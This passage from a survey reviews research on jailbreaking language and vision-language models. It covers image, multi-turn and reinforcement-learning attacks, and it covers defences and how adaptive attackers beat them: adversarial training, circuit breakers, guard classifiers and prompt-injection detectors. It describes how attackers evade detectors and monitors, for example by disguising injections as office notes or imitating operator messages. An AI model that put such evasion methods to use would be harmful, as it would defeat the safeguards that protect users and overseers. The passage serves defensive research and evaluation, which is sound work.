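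Attackers can also use reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. Each successful prompt earns a reward, so the model learns to write more prompts like it. Training takes many queries, but the trained model can then write prompts for new requests with little extra work. The method works badly if every early attempt fails, because there is nothing to reward. Nasr and colleagues include it among the attacks in their study of twelve defences.

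Other attacks spread a request over several messages. Each message may look harmless, and the model's earlier answers make the next step seem natural. A filter that reads one message at a time can easily miss such an attack. The cheap attack in Young's tests worked this way.

Human experts cost more per attempt, but they bring ideas that an automatic search may miss. When suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, a researcher working with Zou and colleagues spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all of them then worked. Newer models need more effort, as the human testers of o1-preview found. However, an expert may also find a general template that anyone can reuse for other requests without further search.

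### Images bring back the easy search

In a chatbot that reads images, the language model receives the image encoder's output as vectors, alongside the vectors for words. Every step from the pixels to the reply is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can run projected gradient descent on the image. The image's vectors don't have to match real tokens, so the attacker avoids the main obstacle to searching for adversarial text.

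Carlini and colleagues attacked four open chatbots through their image inputs. The attack started from an image of random noise, took at most 500 steps and succeeded every time. Although they set no tight limit on changes to the image, the average Euclidean distance between the starting and final images was only 0.9 for the most vulnerable chatbot and 3.9 for the least. Three of the four chatbots used Vicuna, the language model that had mostly resisted the text attacks. This supports the view that the text attacks had failed because their search methods were weak.

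An attack in these experiments succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic word, which is much easier to achieve than useful help with a crime. In one example, an altered image got a chatbot to give advice on murder that it otherwise refused to give, but the advice was poor. The harm an attack can do depends on what information the model can provide as well as on whether it complies.

*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes a way to attack a chatbot using only its image encoder. The attacker makes a harmless-looking picture whose vectors resemble those of a picture that triggers the unwanted behaviour. With a public encoder such as CLIP, the attacker can do this without access to the language model. Adversarially trained encoders, such as ΔCLIP, should make the attack harder.

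### Which image attacks transfer

Companies keep the weights of their leading models secret, so an image attack on those models usually has to be developed on open models and then transferred. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks transfer, using more than 40 open models. They looked for images that would make a model answer many different harmful requests, and counted an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and helpful.

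The search broke every model it attacked within 500 steps, but the resulting images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared an encoder or language model with the one attacked. An image that broke eight models at once could still fail on a ninth.

Attack images transferred only between near copies of a model. Schaeffer and colleagues trained several models from the same starting point on overlapping data, then developed an attack image using one of them. Claude 3 Opus scored the harmfulness of responses to the image at about 87.5% for the attacked model and 40% to 60% for the others, compared with about 15% before the attack. Two more passes through the training data weakened the image's effect on the attacked model, lowering its score to about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without the image. An attacker with eight near copies of the target could usually break it,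 but few attackers have that many near copies of a secret model.

Later researchers report that jailbreaks transfer better between models. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, develop one image using several models and report that it also works on models with designs outside that group. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tests images developed on the open model Qwen-VL, with pixel changes of up to 32/255, on three older closed models. The average success rates were 17.0% for GPT-4o, 29.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 5.9% to 11.6% for an earlier method.

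The success rates behind those averages varied widely. On Gemini, they ranged from 11.4% on one set of requests to 58.7% on another. So image jailbreaks can transfer to closed models, but the evidence is still fairly limited and mostly doesn't cover the newest ones.

Attacks that only make a model misdescribe a picture transfer much better. Li and others claim over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in the title of a 2025 paper, cited in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026). They start with one picture and a target scene, such as a market, and make small changes to the picture until open CLIP encoders represent it much like the target. They never query the closed model while making the changes.

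Nie and colleagues' attack matches several late layers of three encoders at once and favours changes that work equally well on all three, while most such methods match only the encoder's final output. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. Two earlier methods averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same three encoders. More thinking time did not reliably protect the closed models and sometimes made the attack stronger.

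*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) gave further examples from the ordinary web versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described a picture of a pizza as one of elephants. These selected examples show that the problem persists in current products, but not how common it is.

False descriptions probably transfer well because encoders learn similar things from similar pictures and captions. Nie and colleagues found that the late layers of their encoders resembled those of two open chatbots, which fits this explanation. An image jailbreak also has to steer the language model behind the encoder, and developers connect the two in different ways. Text jailbreaks avoid this difficulty because every model can read the same words. This account of the difference is a guess, since Schaeffer and colleagues had no firm explanation for their result.

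Describing a pizza as elephants is harmless in a chat, but a false description can help an attacker when the model's job is to check images. Nie and colleagues also got unsafe pictures past content moderation this way. An attacker who can stop a moderation model from recognising what it should block doesn't need to jailbreak it.

### Models that reason in vectors

Latent-reasoning models do much of their reasoning in a few internal vectors, often only about ten, instead of in text. This takes far less computation than writing the reasoning out. Like the pixels of an image, these vectors can change by tiny amounts, and they give a monitor that reads reasoning no text to check.

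Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested five latent-reasoning models on school mathematics. They used the gradient-guided search to find a five-token prefix that led to a wrong answer without changing the problem. On one set of problems, the accuracy of one of these models, CODI, fell from 56.0% to 3.9%. The model it was built from, which reasons in text, fell from 40.7% to 25.3%. All five latent-reasoning models ended below 5%, while a second text-reasoning model kept 61.4%.

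Part of this difference could come from the search. Written reasoning consists of separate tokens, which can block gradients and hide errors from the attacker, as the faulty image defences did in 2018. But at least some of latent reasoning's weakness seems real, because it also did worse in a test without gradients. In that test, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences containing numbers and counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right with every added sentence.

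The result was less clear for three latent-reasoning models that read images. Changes of up to 4/255 reduced their accuracy on one visual test from 70–73% to 0.3–6.3%. The accuracy of their text-reasoning counterpart also fell, from 42.0% to 8.7%. When Chen and colleagues replaced the reasoning vectors with zeros, accuracy hardly changed, so these models barely used them, and the attack must have worked mainly through other parts of the model.

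All of these models are small and open, and the attacks made them give wrong answers rather than harmful ones. The results are a reason to test larger latent-reasoning models before deploying them, but they don't show how often such models would break their safety rules.

### How often attacks work on three closed models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. The attacker was an open language model without safety training, and it had access only to the tested models' replies.

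The first version of the study covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and counted a reply as harmful if two of three AI judges agreed. One of those judges had confirmed nearly every reply it judged, so in practice a reply needed only one more vote. In the revised version from September 2026, Franco added Fable 5.1 and required agreement from at least four of five judges. The new rule lowered the success rate of the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 from 11.5% to 8.5%. The table gives the revised rates.

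| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Repeated rewriting, on some topics only | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| Tree of rewrites | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked. In nearly 47,000 attempts per model, they succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5. The attacks that worked put the request in a new context, for example by presenting it as part of someone's job. They also tended to work early. About half of the successes from the tree of rewrites came in its first round, so an attacker gains little from a long search with these methods.

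The rates are far below those for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 in 2023, although the requests and judges differ. They are also far below those Young found for several large open models. But each rate covers only one attack. An attacker who tried both persuasion and the tree of rewrites on Fable 5.1 would succeed on 8.8% to 16.4% of requests, depending on how much the two attacks' successes overlap.

Newer versions were not always more robust. For persuasion and the tree of rewrites combined, the attack success rate fell from 5.8% for Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% for Fable 5.1. The ranking also varied by topic. The tree of rewrites succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8, but on about 1% against the two Fable models. On child safety, the success rate was lower for Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than for Fable 5 (10.2%). A company that upgrades its model can't assume that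 the previous version's test results still apply.

The size of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for all methods and topics, which didn't happen. That argument isn't fully convincing, because one-shot persuasion gets no feedback and so may depend more than the other methods on how well the attacker writes. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question.

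Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44% of the prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got an answer, the tree of rewrites succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage against that attack came from empty replies. The gap remained for persuasion, which succeeded 3.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.7% against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. An empty reply stops the attacker, but a model that often returns one might also fail honest users.

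The results also depend on the judges. Fable 5 was the most robust however many votes the rule required, but Opus 4.8 was less robust than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes were enough. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened like a refusal, a warning or a lesson and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that reads only the first lines would misjudge these replies. Nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale.

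The true rates could be higher, because the judges saw only the replies that a faster scoring model had flagged. Rates in a finished product could be lower, because the company may add filters and monitoring that the test left out.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

A successful jailbreak does less harm if it also makes the model less capable. This could happen when an attacker hides a request in a cipher, since the model has to decode the request, answer it and perhaps encode the reply. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of capability in five of Anthropic's Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks that came mostly from experienced testers.

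Researchers put multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences inside each jailbreak and measured how much less accurate each model was than on the plain questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%.

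More capable models lost less, partly because they could read the ciphers. Opus 4.5 decoded several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that used role-play or inserted instructions caused little loss in any model more capable than Haiku 4.5. Longer jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the number of added tokens and the loss.

The loss also depended on the task. Averaged across models, it was 12.0% on a test that mainly needs recall and 21.8% on the one that needs the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. The harmful projects that worry people most would often need many steps, so this loss of performance may still limit what an attacker can achieve with a jailbreak.

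The attacker can avoid much of this loss by leaving the question unchanged. One automated attack searches for a prefix that gets a request past a guard classifier, and the main model can ignore the prefix. The prefix reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by about 2%, and prefixes that fooled the classifier more strongly did not reduce it further.

Zhu and colleagues work for Anthropic and tested only its models, but their result is unwelcome for a developer, so bias in Anthropic's favour is less of a concern. They conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's capability when they argue that the model is safe. That seems right for single questions, where the best models already lose little capability. The evidence for long tasks is still preliminary, but the loss will probably shrink there too if jailbreaks continue to hinder better models less.

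## Adversarial training of language models, from 2024

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried adversarial training on a language task in 2022, before anyone had a workable version for chatbots. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had one language model add a sentence to short passages of fan fiction. They trained a second model to reject any sentence that introduced an injury, with the aim of never letting one through. Most people can recognise an injury in a story, although nobody can write a rule that finds every one.

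The filter was a classifier with 304 million parameters, trained on about 166,000 labelled passages. The team attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but got an injury score below 5%.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

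Before this retraining, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure unaided and 13 minutes with the tool. Against the final classifier, they took 44 minutes unaided and 26 minutes with the tool. Retraining therefore roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, but using the tool offset most of that increase.

Retraining made no visible difference on ordinary passages. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 passages with injuries in a random sample of about 100,000. Two misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the sample was too small to show an improvement. To show a miss rate below one in a million, the team would have needed to label some 125 million random passages to find about three million with injuries, and the classifier would have had to miss none of them.

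The attacks partly caused the shortfall. Contractors had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that a character's father had died earlier. As a result, the training data contained few blatant failures. A team member later spent about 40 minutes using the tool to find a passage that plainly described a violent death, and the final classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. The team had also updated the model only once while contractors were using the tool, so a contractor could reuse the same trick many times.

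The filter could be very strict because a story generator can try another sentence when one is blocked. It blocked any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, which meant rejecting a quarter of harmless ones, and raters still liked the filtered stories as much as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refuses a quarter of harmless questions is close to useless, and refusing harmless requests is the main difficulty with the later methods.

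### Keeping a pool of attacks

Adversarial training of an image classifier creates a new attack for every image in every batch, usually with ten gradient steps. For text, each attack requires a search through combinations of tokens. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that GCG, a gradient-guided suffix search, takes 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 processor. At that rate, a short training run of 500 updates with eight attacks each would need about 1,300 processor-hours for the attacks alone.

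Their method, R2D2, avoids starting each search from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful reply it should produce, and works as follows:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five steps of the suffix search against the current model.
2. Update the model on these prompts, and on ordinary conversations.
3. Return the improved prompts to the pool.
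4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Write $x'$ for an attacked prompt, $h$ for the harmful reply, $r$ for a fixed refusal, and $(u,v)$ for an ordinary question and its answer. The loss is

$$-\log\big(1-p(h\mid x')\big)-\log p(r\mid x')-\log p(v\mid u).$$

The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, the second makes the refusal more likely, and the third preserves ordinary ability. Training took 16 hours on eight processors.

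The suffix search succeeded against the resulting model on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On a conversation test, the model scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without adversarial training.

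*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that common tests understated that loss. Chat software puts standard markers around each user's message. Researchers had included these markers in safety tests but left them out of many ability tests, so a model could learn to refuse whenever it saw them and still do well on both. When Xhonneux and colleagues put the markers around 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, such as a request for a story, the R2D2 model often refused.

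### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search over tokens with one over embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the attacker may move the vector of each token in a harmful request by a small distance $\epsilon$, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average length of such a vector. Ten gradient steps then look for the changes $\delta$ that make the harmful reply most likely:

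$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\log p\big(h\mid E(x)+\delta\big),$$

where $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings. The loss has the same three aims as R2D2's. Each attack takes about 128 times fewer passes through the model than one in R2D2, and the whole training about 299 times fewer.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how much more likely the refusal has become under attack than it was in the original model without one, and does the same for the harmful reply. If $g$ is the difference between these two changes, in logarithms, the loss is

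$$\Big(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the target. The square penalises a difference that is too large as well as one that is too small, which should stop the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

These methods train a model on attacks that make small changes to embeddings, and the changed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text a user could type. In 2025, Dékány and others introduced MixAT, which combines these attacks with real paraphrases of harmful requests. Training with MixAT takes about as long as training with CAT.

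*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on 40 harmful requests. The first figure in each cell is the average success rate of four attacks: the plain request, human-written jailbreaks, the suffix search and AutoDAN, which evolves natural-sounding prompts. The second figure is the score on the 40 harmless requests.

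| Model | No added training | CAT | CAPO | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.6% / 100% | 7.5% / 90% | 22.6% / 97.5% | 1.3% / 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.0% / 100% | 10.0% / 100% | 44.1% / 97.5% | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B | 11.3% / 100% | 10.6% / 97.5% | 0% / 85% | not reported |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% / 100% | 6.3% / 100% | not reported | 3.1% / 90% |

Training on embeddings clearly helps against real prompts, but most of the gain is on Zephyr and Mistral, which complied with at least 80% of the harmful requests even without a jailbreak. CAT made almost no difference on the two Llama models, which already refused most requests. Its effect on Mistral was also less even than the averages suggest. It reduced the success rate of the other three attacks to 2.5% but left the suffix search at 32.5%. With only 40 requests, an attack that never succeeded in the test could still have a true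 success rate of about 7%.

### Why changes to embeddings protect against prompts

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation for a much simpler system. Their model is a linear transformer that reads $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, the attacker can move the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, the attacker instead changes the last $M$ examples themselves, by up to $\rho$ each. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this attack is, up to constant factors, at most

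$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+1.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger training radius $\epsilon$ lowers the limit on the error, so training the model to resist changes in the embeddings also helps it resist changes in the input.

This is a useful first result, but it only bounds the error from above. It doesn't show that the error falls, and the last term remains however large the radius is. The singular values also come from training, so they may change with the radius. Because the radius appears to the fourth power, it has little effect when it is small compared with the smallest singular value. If that value were 1, increasing the radius from 0 to 0.5 would lower the fraction by only 6%.

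The formula suggests avoiding both very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values and called the result ER-CAT. The table shows how often the suffix search succeeded and, as a measure of usefulness, how often a judge model preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success: original / CAT / ER-CAT | Win rate: original / CAT / ER-CAT |
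|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% / 12.6% / 16.4% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% / 7.4% / 7.6% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% / 23.6% / 15.6% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% / 3.4% / 2.4% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% / 20.6% / 16.8% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% / 18.0% / 16.0% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

The losses in usefulness are large. Mistral's win rate fell from 91% to 16% under CAT. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, a Mistral model given the same kind of training got a perfect score on the 40 harmless requests. The two groups used different versions of Mistral and different settings, which may explain part of the gap. But a model can also answer every simple request while giving much worse answers than before, so counting refusals alone can miss most of the damage.

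ER-CAT gave Vicuna a much better balance between robustness and win rate, but gave Llama-3.1 a worse one, with 16 points of win rate lost and one point of robustness against the suffix search gained. It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and less pressure to refuse could by itself have made the answers better. When they varied the penalty's strength fivefold, the results showed no consistent trend.

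### Giving more weight to the hardest attacks

CAT averages its loss over all the attacks in a batch, so many easy attacks can drown out a rare one that works. Zhang and colleagues replaced the average with a loss that gives attack $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(L_i/\tau\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that attack and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose three attacks have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 4. In a plain average, the fourth gets 25% of the weight. At a temperature of 10 it gets 31%, and at a temperature of 1 it gets 87%. The method, WARDEN, derives this rule by assuming that an opponent may shift the mix of training examples by a limited amount, measured by KL divergence. In its better-performing version, it recalculates the temperature for every batch.

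On Mistral, this lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the score on harmless requests fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr, the same change lowered attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. When Zhang and colleagues instead let the temperature adjust gradually during training, CAT on Llama-3-8B reached 0% attack success, but its score on harmless requests fell from 100% to 65%.

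MixAT did better, reaching 0% attack success on Zephyr and 1.3% on Llama-3-8B with perfect scores on harmless requests. This may be because its training attacks were already more varied. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the attacks seen in training gives no guarantee against very different ones.

### Attacking and rerouting hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the changes deeper inside the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part $f$, which turns text into hidden states, and a second part $g$, which turns those into a reply. Projected gradient descent looks for a limited change $\delta$ to the hidden states that makes a chosen bad reply $\tilde y$ most likely:

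$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\log p\big(\tilde y\mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big).$$

Training then makes the model give the right reply despite the change. An earlier, untargeted version of the change only pushed the model away from the right reply.

A developer can use this method without knowing what text would produce the bad behaviour. For instance, if someone has poisoned the training data so that a secret phrase makes the model misbehave, the developer can't train on the phrase but can train against the hidden states that lead to the misbehaviour. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the untargeted version already helped models forget such triggers in some cases.

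In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They also tried to make LAT more efficient in two ways. First, they froze the model and trained only a small correction to its hidden states, limited to a few directions and applied to the last tokens of the text. Second, they used a smaller copy of the model to search for attacks, made by removing the quarter of the units in its feed-forward layers that matter least to the loss. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

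| Method | Success of the suffix search | Computation per step, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | none |
| R2D2 | 58% | 3,750 |
| CAT | 8% | 185 |
| LAT | 2% | 167 |
| He and colleagues | 15% | 140 |

The method used an average of 29.6% less computation per step than LAT across three models, with savings ranging from 41% on a model with 3 billion parameters to only 16% on Llama, the largest. But it also made the suffix search more successful on all three. The better argument for the method is that it cut peak memory use by 57% to 74%. Choosing the right units to remove was essential. In a test on the smallest model, removing a random quarter of the units instead raised the suffix search's success rate from 33% to 95%. Because these models only classify reviews, the experiment can't show whether the method would make a chatbot refuse too much.

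Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and others proposed in 2024, need no attacks during training. The method compares the hidden states of the model being trained with those of a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text, the loss is high when the two sets of states point in similar directions, so the model learns to move away from the states that used to lead to harmful replies. On ordinary text, the loss is high when the two differ. The reasoning is that any successful jailbreak has to bring the model into a state from which it can write the harmful reply. Zou and others reported much lower success rates for many attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with little loss of ability, though adaptive attackers later got past the defence.

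### What is known about the largest models

Published results for these methods come mainly from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion, and their results suggest that larger models learn more from each attack. Mazeika and colleagues studied ordinary chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and robustness within model families, but large differences between families. This suggests that a developer's choice of training matters a great deal at larger sizes too, but it doesn't show that R2D2 or CAT would work at those sizes.

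Developers of the leading models have disclosed some adversarial training, mostly against prompt injection. Google said in 2025 that it fine-tunes Gemini on automatically generated injections. OpenAI said later that year that it uses reinforcement learning to train a model to find injections that work on its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them. Outsiders can't compare either product with an identical model that lacks this training. They also can't tell how much of the low attack success rates that Franco measured on Anthropic's models comes from adversarial training, other safety training or filters. It's therefore hard to say how much robustness adversarial training adds at this scale, or how many harmless requests it makes a leading model refuse.

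### Past attacks and an attacker inside the loop

A developer can collect successful jailbreaks and train a model to refuse them. Many companies probably do this because it is simple, but it differs from adversarial training as the term is used for images. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's weights when the jailbreaks were collected, and let $\delta(\theta)$ be the best attack on a model with weights $\theta$. Training on the collected jailbreaks minimises the loss on $x+\delta(\theta_0)$, so the attack stays fixed as the model changes. Adversarial training minimises the loss on $x+\delta(\theta)$, so the attack changes each time the model improves.

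If the attacks are a fixed collection, the model can learn to recognise them by an incidental feature. For example, if they all end in gibberish, the model can bring its loss close to zero by refusing anything that ends in gibberish, but it remains vulnerable to an attack phrased as a polite request. When the search for attacks continues during training, this shortcut stops working once the attacker finds a way around it. The injury classifier was trained on something closer to a fixed collection, with only a few updates. R2D2 refreshes its attacks throughout training, and CAT and LAT compute new ones at every step.

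New attacks generated during training still cover only the kinds of changes the search is allowed to make. R2D2 trains against attacks on the current model, but the resulting model resists suffixes much better than rewritten requests. CAT keeps its attacks within a small distance of the original embeddings, which excludes most paraphrases. These methods also run only five to ten search steps per update, whereas someone attacking the finished model can run the suffix search for 500 steps or more against fixed weights.

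Retraining a reward model on exploits that a chatbot has just found is also adversarial training, with the chatbot as the live attacker. It needs no separate search for exploits, but it only works on those that people recognise.

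## Guard classifiers and tests by adaptive attackers, from 2024

A guard classifier blocks requests or replies that look harmful, without changing the main model as adversarial training does. It is an AI supervisor, because its output determines what reaches the user. It is also usually a neural network, so an attacker can search for its errors as with any other model.

### How a guard classifier works

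Anthropic's guards are the best documented. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the system should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is not. They then build the guard as follows:

1. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
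2. Language models translate and paraphrase these texts, put them inside known jailbreaks, and invent new jailbreaks.
3. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
4. They fine-tune a language model to give each text a score for harmfulness.
5. They choose a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it.

Models write most of the training data, so a developer can cover a new danger by changing the constitution and running the process again. But the data will probably lack any kind of disguise that neither the developers nor their models thought of.

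The threshold is hard to set because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In ten million exchanges it stops 95 harmful ones and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests. Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests that it chooses to block a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5's cybersecurity guards than for earlier models. As a result, Fable 5 blocks a large share of fairly innocent security work, such as listing the publicly accessible systems on a network.

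A guard can check the request, the reply or both. An input check can stop an attack before the main model writes anything, but it may not recognise a request that the attacker has split up or encoded. An output check examines what the main model wrote. To avoid making users wait for the whole reply, Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict after every token whether the full reply will turn out to be harmful, and to stop the reply once the score passes the threshold. The user will already have seen the text before that point. A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. In one test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard had raised the alarm.

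### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the broadest test so far of whether guards and other defences withstand attackers who adapt to them. The study, later listed at USENIX Security 2026, covers twelve published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or an automatic search not adapted to the defence.

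Each attack repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the best to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: a gradient-based method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm with mutations suggested by a language model, and more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

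| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so the model pays more attention to it | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to leave harmful internal states | 100% |
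| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injected instructions | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions as an agent | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
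| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and compares its actions | 95% |

The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences at the top of the table, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. These rates were accurate for those attacks but almost useless for predicting how well new ones would do.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both stress the user's task, so attackers got around them by presenting the malicious action as something the task required. The defences based on training had learned from weak attacks or from a fixed set prepared in advance, which left them vulnerable to new ones. The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly beat them by imitating messages from the system's operator.

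The results for the four detectors matter most for AI supervision. Three are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The search attack received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which showed how close an attempt was to evading detection. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes and looked harmless out of context. A detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many real notes. Better training can't fully remove this problem if the detector receives only the text and no information about what the user wants.

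Keeping MELON's design secret gave it some protection, but not much. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON works and 95% when the attacker did, because it found instructions that take effect in the real run but not in the comparison run.

People were the most effective attackers. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, 123 on the detectors in the strictest setting and 69 on MELON. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. But this compares one automated attack with the combined results of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better.

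The study has other limits. The attackers had large budgets, so the results don't show how much it takes to break each defence. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence on benchmarks that suited it, with different base models and goals, so PIGuard's 71% and MetaSecAlign's 96% don't show which defence is better. The detectors in the study are much simpler than the systems that protect the leading chatbots. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth using, since they are easy to add and stop careless attackers.

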